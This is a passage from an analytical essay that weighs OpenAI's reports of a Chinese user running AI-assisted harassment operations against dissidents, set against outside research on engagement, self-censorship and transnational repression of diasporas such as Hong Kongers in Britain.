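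Other researchers have noticed part of this problem. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the scale works for operations that need to go viral but less well for those that don't need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic, which in April 2025 had stopped a service that used fake personas to promote political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic wanted new ways to assess operations that build relationships and settle into communities.

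The paper's proposed framework covers community integration, individual conversations between people and AI, and the information contained in AI models. These additions would help measure slow, friendly persuasion. Measuring harassment requires different data, such as how often a target posts before and after a campaign, or whether they stop attending public events.

### Bureaucratic output or power?

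The main objection to Nimmo's and Baker's reading is that large numbers of staff and accounts may only show that the bureaucracy rewards posting. If a manager asks for 50,000 posts, staff can produce them without changing anyone's opinion. By the user's own count, fewer than 0.3 percent of one unit's posts received more than 300 shares or comments.

OpenAI's investigators have made similar criticisms of other operations. They wrote that the Rudnev campaign, like many before it, seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than to achieve it. In an earlier interview with EUvsDisinfo, an EU project on disinformation, Nimmo said that even a persuasive AI-written article finds no readers unless the operator can spread it. He also described the use of AI in influence operations as evolution rather than revolution, since operators mostly add it to work they were already doing.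 CyberScoop similarly concluded from the February report as a whole that, in most cases, AI had a limited role in amplifying existing operations.

Some outside experts take a more serious view. Michael Horowitz was responding only to OpenAI's findings, but Impiombato and Chang, writing for the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, draw on other events. They think China's transnational repression is expanding in both tools and targets. One of their examples is a campaign of AI-generated, sexualized images against Laura Harth of Safeguard Defenders, which became public in May 2026. They argue that generative AI allows such personalized attacks on a larger scale.

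Impiombato and Chang's most striking example involved no fake accounts. RightsCon, a large conference on digital rights, was due to open in Zambia that month. The Zambian government canceled it at the last minute, reportedly under pressure from China over the participation of Taiwanese groups. China is a major investor in Zambian mining and infrastructure. If the reports are right, pressure on one government stopped an entire conference. No one has shown that the unit's 50,000 posts had as large an effect. Impiombato and Chang therefore make a good case that the repression is growing, but a weaker one that online operators are its most important part.

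A critic writing on the website of NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, complained that an NPR story of June 2025 cited only Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports. The critic thought such coverage helped OpenAI present itself as the defender against China and lobby against regulation. The critique predates the "cyber special operations" case, but the point about sourcing applies to "industrialized" too, since reporters took the word from an OpenAI press briefing. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't explain away the rare hashtag or the lookalike accounts.

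The low engagement is strong evidence that the operators did not change many minds. It is much weaker evidence against repression, because an office that wasted nearly all its effort on memes could still frighten a family with one visit.

### Did the targets fall silent?

The user claimed the operations had done real damage. According to OpenAI, the status reports referred to dissidents who had lost followers, become less active or given up, and some of the user's prompts claimed that dissidents' accounts had been taken down. OpenAI published no names or figures that would let anyone check this.

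OpenAI did check three of the targets and found that the X accounts of Li, Hui and @xu96175836 were all still active on 30 November 2025, so the operations had not driven any of them off the platform. But OpenAI does not report that the user had claimed otherwise about these three, and someone can keep an account active while posting half as often or avoiding the subjects that brought the abuse. Hui's account was active but restricted. OpenAI recorded its follower count on only one day, so the figure can't show whether Hui had been losing followers.

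The choice of accounts also matters. Dissidents who gave up and deleted their accounts would be the sort of people the user was boasting about, but they would be harder for investigators to find than dissidents who are still posting.

Research on exiles suggests that the kinds of effects the user claimed are plausible. *Digital Transnational Repression*, by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explains that targeted activists may censor themselves, use digital tools less and cut ties with people in their home country. Fear of surveillance can also lead members of a diaspora to isolate themselves from one another. HRF's *The Lasting Impacts of Transnational Repression* describes broken coalitions and lasting psychological harm. Neither work shows that the user's teams caused such effects.

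People who censor themselves can also remain active online. *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?* (2026) draws on interviews with Bangladeshis abroad who had campaigned online against the Awami League, then Bangladesh's ruling party. Some less prominent critics deleted their online activity before traveling home. The study found that self-censorship probably kept people from making full use of social media but also let them maintain a presence there. If Chinese exiles behave similarly, some accounts may be active because their owners have become more careful about what they post.

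The most detailed recent figures come from Hong Kong Watch, a British campaign group that surveyed more than 1,000 Hong Kongers in Britain in 2026. Two-thirds felt at risk of transnational repression, and 86 percent said taking part in public events in Britain put relatives in Hong Kong at risk. Benson, the group's head of advocacy and research, reports in *Transnational Repression of Hong Kongers in the UK Is Disturbingly Common* that 42 percent avoided such events because of the danger.

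These numbers are alarming, but they provide little evidence about trolling. The most common worries were that informants had infiltrated Hong Kong groups and that someone might identify, photograph or dox participants. Respondents were still politically engaged, largely through petitions, letters and other written or online means. Many had apparently withdrawn from public gatherings and kept using the internet as the safer option, a result that an online harassment campaign would be unlikely to aim for.

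In Hong Kong Watch's survey, 16.8 percent of respondents said they had personally experienced infiltration of a group. Benson rounded this up to one-fifth and estimated that roughly 40,000 people had been affected. In a population of 200,000, 16.8 percent would be about 34,000, and even that assumes the respondents were typical. People who worry about repression may be more willing than others to answer a human-rights group's questions about it.

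Harassment of prominent activists can backfire. Hong Kong's authorities have offered bounties of HK$1 million ($130,000) for 19 activists abroad, and unknown people have distributed "wanted" posters or sexualized fake images in the neighborhoods of some of those targeted. Benson calls the attacks a "massive own goal" because they brought media attention to young activists such as Chloe Cheung and Carmen Lau. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a similar response from two targets of AI-generated images. Apple Ni spoke publicly about the abuse, and Harth named Spamouflage as the culprit.

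Benson's findings suggest that the same repression can make a few well-known activists louder while many ordinary people withdraw. OpenAI's check of three established accounts could not have detected the withdrawal. Testing for it would require asking people who rarely or never post about politics whether they would like to, and what stops them.
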